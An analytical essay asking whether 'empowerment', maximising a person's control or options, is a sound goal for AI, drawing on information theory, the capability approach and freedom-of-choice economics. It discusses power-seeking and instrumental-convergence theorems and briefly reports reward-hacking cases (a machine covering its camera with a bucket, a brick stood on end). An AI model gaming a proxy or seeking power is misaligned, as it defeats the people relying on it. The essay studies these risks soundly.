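# Do People Value Control and More Options? Judging Empowerment as a Goal for AI

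## Why an AI might be told to give people more options

An empowerment objective is an instruction to an AI system to increase a person's control over their surroundings, or the range of outcomes they could bring about. Some machine-learning researchers propose it as an alternative to the more familiar approach, in which an assistant works out what someone wants and then helps them get it. An empowering assistant removes obstacles and leaves the choice of goal to the person, so it doesn't have to work out what they want.

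The measure behind the idea dates from 2005, and its inventors were thinking of animals and robots looking after themselves. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained a machine to increase a human's control instead of its own, and tested it with real users. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that help programmers write code. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the newest statement of the idea. Their system would increase people's ability to reach a wide range of goals they might have, without holding any beliefs about what a particular person wants. Their working hypothesis is that this is enough to make an AI both safe and useful.

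A machine with a model of the world can compute how much control a person has, but not their wellbeing, meaning how well their life goes for them. The proposal is therefore to have the machine pursue control as a measurable proxy for wellbeing. This works only as long as people's wellbeing rises and falls with their control.

### When the machine guesses wrong

Much of the theory of helpful machines builds on the assistance game, in which a human and a machine work towards one goal that only the human knows. The machine infers the goal from what the human does, but it can infer the wrong one. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors and infers that a person wants door B when they want door C.

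They also measured this in a simulation on a grid. Heavy blocks surrounded a simulated human who was trying to reach a particular square, and an assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant had two candidate goals and one was the true goal, the human reached it in all 100 trials. When the true goal was missing from the list, success fell to 92% for a human starting in a corner and 55% for one starting in the centre. Making every square a candidate didn't help, with success rates of 90% and 50%. Typically, the assistant failed by pushing a block onto the true goal. The human then walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stood still until time ran out. An assistant that increased the human's control avoided this problem, though by slower routes.

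The difficulty also arises outside the grid example. That example is weak support for a research programme, because the grid has only a few blocks and an assistant that could ask a question would have avoided the problem. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, point out that people act in ways that do not serve their own goals, sometimes do not know those goals, and change their minds. Ellis and colleagues describe programmers who accept a large block of suggested code and then spend their time fixing the one assumption it got wrong. Clarifying questions would help, but they would interrupt people who are trying to concentrate.

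Even an AI that guessed a person's goal perfectly would still have to choose how to help. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, heavy objects block a hallway. A robot could move the objects or carry the person to the far end. The person gets there either way, but moving the objects lets them make the trip themselves.

### Control, measured in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a single quantity underlying several things that organisms seem to pursue, such as sugar for a bacterium, rank for a chimpanzee and money for a person. Each brings more options and more influence. They borrowed from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, because simply counting the available actions would ignore that two actions can have the same result and that one action can have different results on different occasions.

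Treat the person's actions as the message sent, and the state of things some steps later as the message received. If an outsider who saw only the later state could work out what the person had done, the actions made a difference. If the later state carries no trace of them, they made none. Mutual information puts a number on this:

$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here *A* stands for the actions, *S* for the later state, and *H* for uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the later state and subtracts whatever remains once one knows the actions. Empowerment is the largest value this can reach over all the ways the person might choose what to do:

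$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

Suppose a person chooses among four doors to four different rooms, and the chosen door always opens. An outsider who doesn't know the choice faces four equally likely rooms, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the choice removes all of it, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If one of the four doors instead opens at random, whatever the person does, knowing the choice removes none of the uncertainty and empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, even though the person might see just as many rooms over a month. If the chosen door opens 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, empowerment is about 0.64 bits, roughly two-thirds less than when the chosen door always opens.

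An option adds to a person's empowerment only if they can use it and it leads somewhere new. In Du and colleagues' example, a robot that opens all four doors gives the person no more empowerment than if it opened only B and C, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C. Empowerment is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of options adds one bit, whether from two to four or from a thousand to two thousand.

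The measure concerns what a person could do, whether or not they do it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. That agent has more control even if it stays in its room. The measure also depends on how much the person's own actions determine what happens. If an assistant opens the doors on its own timetable, the person can still reach every room, but their choices no longer decide which one they enter. Yang and colleagues note that a measure of which states remain reachable would show no change.

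Some recent work drops the maximum and computes the information in what the person actually does, which is easier to estimate. Myers and colleagues call this effective empowerment. It differs from the maximum because somebody who always takes the same door scores zero, no matter how many other doors they could have taken.

Researchers also differ over what to count as the later state. Klyubin and colleagues used the agent's own later sensor readings, so control that the agent never perceives does not count. Their example is a neuron that you can make fire without noticing, though a neurosurgeon might notice. Later papers mostly use the state of the world. Cannell (2022) gives one reason in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. If sensor readings were used, a mirror would score very well because every movement shows up in it.

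Neither version measures perceived control, which is how much control a person believes they have. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button and sees the light change wrongly believes they controlled it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, similarly distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which is skewed if the agent's model of the world is poor.

### What an unused option is worth

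Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle to open, because they prefer to be prepared, not because they have compared possible futures with and without it. The option value of a choice is the value of keeping it open in case one later wants or learns something new.

If a refundable plane ticket costs 100 and a non-refundable one costs 80, a traveller with a 30% chance of cancelling should expect to pay 70 on average for the refundable ticket, so the flexibility is worth the higher price. With a 10% chance of cancelling, the refundable ticket's expected cost is 90, and the non-refundable ticket is the better buy. The expected costs are equal when the chance of cancelling is 20%.

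The right ticket depends on how likely the traveller is to fly, which empowerment doesn't measure. Either ticket lets the traveller fly or stay at home, so empowerment is one bit in both cases. Measuring it over a longer period would probably favour the refundable ticket, because a traveller who cancelled would have 100 to spend on other things. But it would favour that ticket by the same margin for someone who is certain to fly. An AI that bought tickets on this basis would make such travellers pay extra for a refund they won't use.

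### Why the same means might serve most ends

An assistant that knows nothing about a person's goals can help only if some things are useful whatever those goals are. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that such things exist. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it as a warning. Survival, money, information and open options are useful for almost any goal, so a machine with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them, which could harm us. The empowerment objective applies the same reasoning to helping people. If options are useful for nearly every goal, an assistant that gives a person more of them should be helping, whatever that person wants.

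An example shows what "most goals" means. A stranger has a favourite among three rooms, A, B and C, and as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to be the favourite. Somebody has to lock either C or both A and B. Locking C is sensible because it leaves the favourite open two times in three, but it still shuts out a stranger who wanted C.

Formal results suggest that having more options is useful for a wide range of goals. The best known is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, described in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026). It compares two positions, one of which offers everything the other does, up to a relabelling of states, and perhaps more. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, the position with more options is more valuable at least as often as the other. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney,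 2025) uses decision trees and arbitrary goals over final outcomes. It proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take a branch that keeps every prospect of the other branch and adds to them. If the addition extends the prospects in every direction, as more of an all-purpose resource might, the agent is almost certain to take it.

Thorstad thinks such theorems prove much less about dangerous machines than people suppose. He argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he still would not rob a bank. This criticism does little to weaken the case for the empowerment objective, which depends only on the claim that options help.

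Another of his objections is stronger. If a machine's off switch, a single dead-end state, were replaced with a large network of trivially different states in which the machine counts sheep, the theorem implies that most agents would then prefer to go there. Nobody believes they would, because the number of states can grow without adding anything worth choosing.

Tarsney adds a limit. Most real choices close some possibilities and open others, so neither option keeps open everything the other does, and often you can't tell which gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, an assistant would face this problem if it had to choose between a job offer abroad and a flat near family for someone whose wishes it had agreed not to consider.

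The claim that power helps people pursue their goals can be made true by definition. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* follows the existing literature in using "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. But the AI computes empowerment in bits, and more bits are not guaranteed to help people in this way.

Myers and colleagues offer what they believe is the first proof connecting empowerment to reward. If a person pursues their goals with some consistency and can eventually reach every state, and the assistant looks far enough ahead, then effective empowerment puts a lower bound on the person's average reward. But that average is over goals drawn uniformly from all possible goals, so a person is as likely to care about having a flooded kitchen as a dry one. Human goals cluster, and the theorem does not cover a person whose goals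 all fall within a small part of that range.

Cannell makes the boldest case, in an essay for the online forum LessWrong. He argues that at least one of four things must be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments; a drive towards approximate empowerment is no use to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's; an AGI will not learn models of itself and of others; or the difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises. He finds the first three hard to believe. If the fourth is true, an altruistic AGI would be nearly the same machine as the selfish one people fear, except that it would maximise humans' empowerment instead of its own, and it would be capable for the same reasons.

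Cannell supports this with an account of how human values evolved. At 100 neural cycles a second, reproduction comes about a hundred billion cycles after birth, too far off for a brain to plan for directly. We therefore evolved nearer aims, such as curiosity, status and fun, and Cannell reads most of them as forms of empowerment or steps towards it. On this view, a machine that empowers us would serve most of what we value without having to learn each value separately. He grants exceptions, sex above all, and suggests that a machine could use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. Commenters on the essay objected, among other things, that such a machine would have people accumulate resources and never use them.

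The weakness of the evolutionary argument is that it ties empowerment to reproductive fitness rather than wellbeing. Salge and colleagues, who state the same hypothesis more cautiously, describe empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, and preparedness as a proxy for fitness. A drive can be very good at keeping a lineage going and still do little to make anyone's life go well.

### What would count as a better life

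Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. *Wellbeing*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, lists three common answers, which differ on how an extra option affects a person's wellbeing.

If wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, an option matters only for the experiences it leads to and how it feels to have it. If wellbeing is the satisfaction of desires, options look better because they help people get whatever they want, though an extra option does nothing for someone content with the one they have. On a third view, wellbeing consists of several goods that improve a person's life whether or not they want them. The textbook's examples are happiness, health, relationships and knowledge, but not control. If the list did include control, having more of it would make a person's life better even if they never used it.

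Bales identifies a kind of power that is closer to all three theories than bits are, the capacity to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming social ties and finding some meaning. The 2005 measure gives such outcomes no extra weight, so a room with a friend in it counts as one state, the same as a room with different wallpaper.

### What has to hold

A proxy can follow its target closely in ordinary cases and fail once a system optimises it hard. Health, money and schooling ordinarily raise both a person's options and their wellbeing. But a capable system will search for the easiest ways to raise the measured number of options, and those often don't improve wellbeing. For example, four good rooms are worth 2 bits, while a corridor of 1,024 empty, numbered cupboards is worth 10.

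Thorstad gives two real examples from simple systems. One machine earned reward for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another machine's designers wanted it to stack a red brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top when it let go, but it just stood the red brick on end and let go.

Cannell replies that empowerment is an exception among proxies. He says that over a long enough horizon, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals converge on one path, and empowerment estimates that path directly, so optimizing it harder does no damage. This argument needs the convergence thesis to hold in full, including in the many cases where Tarsney finds no ranking. Thorstad argues instead that language models understand instructions well enough not to take them too literally. When told to cure cancer as fast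 as possible, for example, GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours for the sake of research. This is some reassurance about a machine given instructions in plain English, but less about an empowerment objective, which is a formula designed to work without an understanding of what people want.

The proposal can therefore succeed only if people want control. If they would often rather have someone else decide, an AI that keeps returning decisions to them is a nuisance. It is also imposing a goal of its own when it is supposed to have none.

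For empowerment to be a good goal, control also has to make people's lives better, on at least one defensible account of "better". Surveys that ask people how much say they have over their lives measure perceived control, while an empowerment objective over states of the world targets actual control. If the benefit comes from believing you have control, an AI that gave someone more options without their noticing would not help them, but one that merely flattered them into feeling in control would. Findings about perceived control therefore support the objective only where people's beliefs about their control are roughly accurate.

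The link between control and wellbeing must also hold when a capable system optimizes hard for the measure. This is the hardest condition to test, because the evidence that people with more control live better comes from a world where nobody has yet created options by the thousand.

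## Is freedom part of a good life or only a means to it?

Options may be good for people only because they lead to other things, such as health or company. But freedom may also be part of a good life in itself, in which case even unused options do people some good. The best-known argument for this view is the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began to set out in 1979. In *The Capability Approach*, Robeyns and Byskov (2025) identify its two core claims as that the freedom to achieve wellbeing is of primary moral importance and that we should understand wellbeing in terms of what people are able to do and be.

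### Fasting and starving

Sen (1985) argues in *The Standard of Living* that wealth and happiness are both flawed measures of how well people live. Economists often look at income and possessions, but the richer of two poor people may eat more and still be worse nourished because of a fast metabolism and a parasite. Nobody would say that the richer one lives better. Happiness can't be the only measure either, because someone who is poor, ill and overworked may have learnt to be content with that life.

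The things that matter are what people manage to be and do, such as being well nourished. Sen calls these functionings. A capability is a person's real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use that freedom.

People with the same resources can have very different capabilities. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, points out that a disabled person can do far less than an able-bodied one on the same income. He also cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame cost more in a rich society, where everyone else dresses better. Empowerment accounts well for disability because it depends on what a particular person can bring about. But it would not account for shame unless the designers included other people's opinions in the state of the world.

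The standard example of a capability compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to eat, while the other could eat but is fasting for religious reasons. Sen later made the same comparison between a famine victim and Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule.

Empowerment also distinguishes a person who is fasting from one who is starving. If the only outcomes are eating and not eating, the person who is fasting can bring about either and so has one bit of empowerment, while the starving person has zero. Effective empowerment may not distinguish them, because it depends on what people actually do. Someone who fasts every day scores zero, just like someone who has no food.

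Suppose a person can choose among four styles of life, A, B, C and D, and chooses A. Then the other three become unavailable. Sen says only that it is "not absurd" to see some loss here, even though the person would have chosen A anyway. He thinks it largely right to judge a standard of living by the life someone actually leads, with some extra value for the alternatives. Empowerment depends only on how many lives are available. It falls from two bits to zero when B, C and D disappear, but it would stay at two bits if all four remained available and life A became much worse.

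Sen also doesn't measure freedom by counting options. If x is better than y, and y is better than z, he ranks a choice between x and z above a choice between y and z, even though each offers two options and so is worth one bit. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter, think freedom also has value that doesn't depend on how good the particular options are.

### Agency and process

People sometimes use their freedom to benefit their country, a football team or a relative rather than themselves. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen) treats wellbeing and agency as two perspectives on a person, neither of which includes the other. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 2000) defines an agent as someone who acts and brings about change, and whose achievements we can judge by their own values and objectives. Someone who gives their life for a cause that succeeds has achieved a great deal as an agent without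 a matching gain in wellbeing.

An AI might therefore give someone more control, and that person might use it to serve a cause they believe in, making their own life harder. If control is only a proxy for wellbeing, the AI has failed. That conclusion is awkward, because the obvious remedy would be to steer people away from their causes for their own good, and the proposal was supposed to let people choose their own goals.

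Freedom has two aspects in this account. The opportunity aspect is what a person can achieve, and the process aspect is whether they are free to decide. Sen imagines a woman named Natasha who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities make her stay home and polish other people's shoes, she loses both the evening she wanted and the freedom to decide. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have chosen, but they still violate the process aspect of her freedom. Her empowerment over the evening is zero bits in both cases, so the measure reflects the coercion but doesn't distinguish an order to do what she wanted from an order to polish shoes.

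Process also includes fairness between people. Women tend to live longer than men when both receive the same care, so if the only goal were an equal capability to live long, there would be a reason to give men more medical attention. Sen thinks that fair treatment could override this reason, and that capabilities alone cannot account for fair treatment. An AI serving many people would also need a rule for treating them fairly, which the formula for one person's empowerment doesn't include.

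Some historical evidence suggests that people care a lot about process. Sen cites the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman, who report that after the abolition of slavery in the United States, many planters tried to rebuild their work gangs with paid labour. They offered wages more than double what the workers had received as slaves, and most still failed. But gang labour was brutal, and freed people had good reasons to avoid their former owners, so the episode doesn't isolate the value of deciding for oneself.

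### Which freedoms count

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum shares much of this view but thinks it needs a list of the freedoms that matter. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that a general call for more freedom is too vague to guide anyone, because some freedoms limit others and some are trivial or bad. A landlord's freedom to evict, for instance, limits a tenant's freedom to stay.

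Martha Nussbaum asks what a life worthy of human dignity requires. Her list has ten items: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a society is not fully just, however rich it is, unless it guarantees every citizen all ten up to some threshold.

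Control is only one of the ten items on this list, and it means such things as taking part in politics and holding property. Nussbaum also insists that a right on paper is not enough. Women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but may face violence if they leave the house, so they lack the capability. Empowerment could easily fail to reflect this. A woman who can either stay at home or vote and be beaten for it has two outcomes to choose between, which is one bit, the same as a woman who can stay at home or vote in safety.

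Nussbaum's approach also differs from an empowerment objective because it sets a threshold. An assistant that aimed to bring everyone up to that threshold could finish, whereas one that maximised bits of empowerment would always have a reason to add more.

Sen has often named capabilities that matter, such as being well nourished, being educated and taking part in public life. He rejects a single list that theorists fix for every society and purpose. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, compares a final list to a mausoleum. He thinks that different uses call for different lists and weights, and that people should settle them through public discussion. His disagreement with Nussbaum is smaller than it sounds, because she calls her list revisable and leaves each society to fill in the details.

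Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, doubts that Sen can stay as neutral as he wants to. Sen asks people to work out what they have reason to value through reflection and debate. This assumes that reflection and debate are valuable, which no earlier debate established.

Leaving the list out of an AI's objective does not make the objective neutral either. A formula that counts every distinguishable state equally still has a list, which is all the states, and weights, which are equal. Somebody chose them, probably because they made the mathematics easier.

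The philosopher Richard Arneson attacked the capability approach on this point in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989). He says he doesn't care whether he can trek to the South Pole or scratch his neighbour's dog at the moment when it itches most, since he neither wants nor expects to do these things. Everyone has countless capabilities like these, so somebody has to say which ones matter. If that depends on people's own preferences, the approach becomes a theory about opportunities to satisfy preferences. Otherwise, the theorist needs a standard of what is good for people that can overrule what they want.

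Sen can accept part of this criticism because he already judges options by how good they are. Nussbaum accepts that she needs a standard and offers human dignity. The criticism is a bigger problem for empowerment, which is supposed to work without knowing people's preferences or having a theory of what is good for them, so it counts both the trek and the itchy dog toward the total.

### Goods that arrive without a choice

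Another philosopher, G. A. Cohen, objected in the 1990s that the approach makes wellbeing look too "athletic", because it overlooks benefits that people receive without doing anything. A baby benefits from milk without exercising any freedom. If a government gets rid of malaria, residents are better off, though most had no part in it.

Sen answered that these people do gain a kind of freedom, which he calls effective freedom. They would choose to live without malaria, and now they can, even though somebody else operates the controls. But his reply separates freedom from control, and the empowerment objective depends on control. Villagers' actions don't affect whether there is malaria, so removing it gives them no extra bits of control over it. They might gain bits elsewhere, because healthy people can do more. But an AI could score even higher by getting rid of malaria and installing a switch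 in each house that brings it back.

In *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, Begon (2016) defends the capability approach differently, arguing that capabilities can be the right measure of what a just society should distribute without being a full account of wellbeing. A capability theorist can therefore agree with Cohen that passive benefits make lives better. Someone who wants an AI to increase people's control for the sake of their wellbeing can't use this defence. They need wellbeing to increase with control, but much of what makes a baby's life go well doesn't depend on how much the baby controls.

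### When people stop wanting what they can't have

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the story, is about adaptive preferences, which are wants that have shrunk to fit what is available. The fox doesn't intend to change its mind, and Elster distinguishes this from deliberately learning to want less, as a Stoic might.

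Sen argues that this process often begins with social inequality. People whom society treats badly stop wanting what others confidently expect, because they have lost hope and fear disappointment. His examples include a slave, a person broken by unemployment and a "tamed housewife". Such people may get everything they dare to want and still live badly. Nussbaum adds that if governments simply ask women what they prefer, the answers will favour the status quo, because many women have adjusted to second-class status.

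This gives the empowerment objective an advantage over inferring people's goals. An assistant that infers a woman's goals from her behavior could learn her reduced wants and serve them efficiently. If she has stopped trying a locked door, that assistant has no evidence that she would like to go through it, but an empowering assistant would unlock it anyway.

A theorist can too easily use adaptation to dismiss anyone who is content with few options. If losing an option makes people unhappy, the theorist can say that freedom matters, and if it doesn't, that they have adapted. A claim that people have adapted therefore needs evidence other than their contentment.

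Some signs can show that people have adapted to having fewer options. Sen distinguishes what people want or enjoy from what they value, and notes that someone can sensibly say they still value a thing but have learnt to be happy without it. Researchers can ask people about this directly. Elster suggests looking at what happens when the options come back. If someone stuck in the countryside comes to prefer it to the city, but the preference disappears as soon as they are free to move, it was probably an adaptation.

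The worst deprivations can be identified without relying on what people say they want. Sen reported that in India, females died at higher rates than males in most age groups under about 35, except among newborns, and that women and girls used medical services less. These figures would be no less alarming if the women said in a survey that they were satisfied.

### What capability surveys can show

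Researchers have also tested whether people with more capabilities are more satisfied with their lives. In an early study, *Capabilities and Well-Being* (2005), Paul Anand, Graham Hunter and Ron Smith looked for questions that matched items on Nussbaum's list in the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same households every year. Using regression, a method for estimating how several factors together relate to an outcome, they found that many of the answers, though not all, were associated with higher life satisfaction.

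Household surveys record mostly what people have and do, and little about what they could do. Anand, Hunter and other colleagues therefore wrote their own questionnaire for *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), with more than 60 indicators, and about 1,000 adults in Britain answered it. Indicators from many parts of life were again associated with higher satisfaction, after accounting for personality. The pattern was broadly similar for men and women and across age groups.

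These results are better evidence that a link exists than that it is large. In a sample of 1,000, a simple correlation of about 0.06 is enough to be statistically significant by the usual standard, yet it would account for less than 0.5% of the variation in satisfaction. The direction of the link is also uncertain. Satisfied people may take a rosier view of their options, which would inflate the link, and controlling for personality removes only some of this bias. But if people with few options have adapted and learnt to be satisfied, the surveys understate what they are missing.

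A more basic problem is that Nussbaum's list is full of things that people like having. People who are able to be healthy and safe usually are, and their health and safety may be why they are satisfied. To find out whether the freedom matters in itself, researchers would have to compare people who live the same way but have different alternatives, like the person who fasts and the person who starves. A correlation between capabilities and satisfaction across a population doesn't make that comparison.

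### Opportunity without wellbeing

The economist Robert Sugden defends opportunity without claiming that it improves people's lives. Economists have traditionally assumed that people have consistent preferences, so more choice lets them get more of what they prefer. Psychologists have since found many cases in which people's choices depend on how the options are presented. One common response is that experts should work out what people would choose if they reasoned well, and guide them towards it.

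In *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004), Sugden instead argues that people want to be able to get whatever they turn out to want when the time comes, and that this is reasonable even for someone whose wants are inconsistent. Suppose a customer orders whichever of tea or coffee the menu lists first. There may be no fact about which drink they really prefer. But a café that serves both lets them have whichever they want that day, and they can be glad of this without having a consistent ranking.

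This fits an empowering assistant quite well, because it doesn't need the person to have a stable goal. It would also change what counts as success, because the AI would be giving people something they want, and evidence that it had made their lives better or worse would no longer decide whether it had succeeded. But the argument doesn't apply to people who don't want more opportunity, so its strength depends on how many people do, and in which parts of their lives.

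### If freedom does count

If freedom is part of wellbeing, then having more control improves a person's wellbeing in at least one respect, even if it makes them less happy. Evidence that extra options reduce happiness would therefore not be enough to reject the empowerment objective, because one would still have to weigh the lost happiness against the freedom gained.

Sen's principle of dominance can rank some lives without weighing one valuable thing against another. If one life has more of some valuable thing than another life, and no less of any other valuable thing, it is the better life. By this test, an assistant that unlocks a door to a useful room and changes nothing else has made someone's life better, even if the person never goes in.

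Most help also changes other things, and then the assistant needs to know how much each is worth. Sen suggests that a range is often enough. Suppose people agree that the option of a second career is worth between one and five hours of their free time a week. An assistant should then provide the option if it takes half an hour a week, but not if it takes ten hours. If it takes three hours, the range doesn't settle the question, and the assistant should probably ask.

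An AI that maximises bits would not make this comparison. It would count lost free time only if the loss reduced what the person could bring about, and it would provide the second career whenever doing so raised the total number of bits. Counting freedom as part of wellbeing does not justify a corridor of 1,024 empty cupboards either. Sen and Nussbaum value the freedom to live in ways that people have reason to value, and a choice of cupboards adds almost nothing to that freedom.

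## How to measure how much choice someone has

An AI can increase people's freedom only if it can tell when one person has more of it than another. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly by comparing menus. A menu, or opportunity set, is all the options open to a person at one time.

Suppose a traveller has to reach another town tomorrow and can take either a red car or a blue car that is otherwise the same. Most people would probably agree that replacing the blue car with a train gives her more choice, but that then adding a bicycle with failing brakes doesn't. It is hard to get both results from a measure that uses no information about what people want.

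### Three axioms that lead to counting

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer. The no-choice axiom is that all single-option menus offer equal freedom, because none of them offers a choice. The expansion axiom is that two options offer more freedom than either one alone. The independence axiom is that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they rank against each other.

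Each axiom sounds reasonable. But if we also require the ranking to be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C), only one ranking satisfies them all:

$$A \succeq B \iff |A| \geq |B|$$

Here *A* ⪰ *B* means that menu *A* offers at least as much freedom as menu *B*, and |*A*| is the number of options in *A*. The amount of freedom depends only on the number of options.

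The proof swaps options one at a time. By the no-choice axiom, the blue car alone ties with the train alone. If the red car is added to both, independence implies that the two cars tie with the red car and the train. Similarly, the red car alone ties with the bicycle alone, so adding the train to both makes the red car and the train tie with the bicycle and the train. The two cars therefore tie with the bicycle and the train, although these menus have no options in common. Repeating such swaps shows that any two menus of the same size tie.

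The last step is to show that larger menus are better than smaller ones. The expansion axiom implies that the two cars are better than the red car alone. Adding the train to both menus preserves this ranking, so the two cars and the train are better than the red car and the train. Since all two-option menus are equally good, any three options are better than any two. Repeating this step shows that four options are better than three, and so on.

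Pattanaik and Xu call counting naive in their own summary and weren't recommending it. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the field by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), includes them among the many people who find it too naive. The theorem is better understood as a warning, because it derives a poor measure from axioms that sound harmless. Anyone who thinks a car and a train offer more choice than two cars has to reject at least one of the axioms.

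### Which axiom is to blame

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find which one was responsible for the problem. If we require only that a second option never reduces freedom, just one more ranking is possible, in which all menus tie. If we also apply independence only when adding options, and not when removing them, we can count options up to some limit, so that six, say, are no better than five. But all these rankings still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is mainly responsible.

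Sen had objected to this axiom with an example that Barberà and colleagues quote. You want to walk home, but in one case you can only walk, and in the other you can only hop on one leg. Each menu has one option, yet Sen finds it absurd to say that you have as much effective freedom when you can only hop as when you can only walk.

One response is to separate freedom from freedom of choice, which the axioms treat as the same thing. Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that a person can have the first without the second, and can gain either without gaining the other. Someone who can only walk home is free to walk but has no choice about how to get there, and someone who can only hop home has no choice either. The no-choice axiom is then plausible for choice but not for freedom. This distinction saves the axiom neatly, but an AI's designers still have to decide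 which of the two they want to increase.

Foster interprets the theorem more charitably, to mean that counting is roughly all anyone can do if they know only that the options are different. But we usually know more about the options than that.

### Similar options and different ones

*Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity* (Bervoets and Gravel, 2006) criticises measures of choice that ignore how different the options are. Having to drive a blue car may leave you as unfree as having to take the train. But if a red car is added in both cases, it doesn't follow that you have the same amount of choice in each, since we usually know that two cars are more alike than a car and a train.

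In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed sorting the options into as few groups of similar options as possible and counting the groups. The two cars form one group, so they score 1, while the car and the train score 2. This corrects the most obvious fault of counting options, but it requires a yes-or-no answer to whether two options are similar. In *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) discuss an awkward case, which we can illustrate with a small car, a van and a minibus. The van is similar to both of the others, but they are not similar to each other. The small car and the minibus need two groups with or without the van, so adding the van doesn't raise the score.

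Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe's measure, from 2002, allows for degrees of similarity. It gives a value to each attribute that options can have, then adds up the values of the attributes in the menu, counting each attribute only once. Suppose being a car, a train or a bicycle is worth 5, and each colour of car is worth 1. The two cars score 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the red car and the train score 5 + 1 + 5 = 11. The values are hard to justify. Bervoets and Gravel note that biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but not that it differs exactly twice as much.

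Bervoets and Gravel's alternative needs only a ranking of which pairs of options differ more. It compares menus by their two most dissimilar options. But if walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, a person with only those two has as much diversity by this measure as someone who can also drive or cycle. Bervoets and Gravel find this hard to accept.

Diversity measures also do badly with the dangerous bicycle. Because it is unlike a car or a train, it raises the score to 3 groups on Pattanaik and Xu's measure and to 16 on the weighted one. *Measuring Consumer Freedom* (Chen, Rommeswinkel and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. A shopper can buy free-range eggs or eggs from caged hens. If the shop replaces the caged hens' eggs with rotten ones, the options become more diverse, but the shopper has arguably lost freedom.

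### The best option, now and later

Economists traditionally value a menu by its best option, a measure they call indirect utility. If the traveller values the trip at 10 by either car, 4 by train and 1 by bicycle, all three menus are worth 10. Adding the bicycle doesn't raise a menu's value, which seems right, but adding the train doesn't raise it either. By this measure, she would lose nothing if somebody took away every option except the one she was about to choose, but Sen allowed that this could be a real loss.

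Some economists have tried to combine the quality of the best option with the number of options. One rule compares the best options first and uses the number of options only to break ties. Under this rule, adding the bicycle to a menu of the car and the train again makes the menu better, because the best option is the same and there are more options. If the rule instead compares the number of options first and uses quality to break ties, a menu of a train and a bicycle with failing brakes is better than a menu with only a car.

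The economist David Kreps gave a more convincing reason to value unused options. In a 1979 paper, he modelled people who choose a menu now and an option from it later, when their tastes may have changed. Flexibility is then valuable for the same reason as a refundable ticket. Foster describes a version by Kenneth Arrow, who gave each possible set of tastes a probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the traveller will have heavy luggage, in which case the values above apply. Otherwise she will want to work on the way, which makes the train worth 10 and each car 4. A menu of the two cars is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. A menu of the red car and the train is worth 10, because one of them is worth 10 in either case. Adding the bicycle to either menu would not raise its value, because she would never choose it.

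Those are the answers we wanted, but to get them we had to know what the traveller might want and how likely she was to want it. Without the probabilities, we can still rank one menu above another when it is at least as good whatever she turns out to want. Often we can't rank them this way, such as when one menu has only a car and the other has only a train. If she might have any tastes at all, we can rank two menus only when one contains everything in the other.

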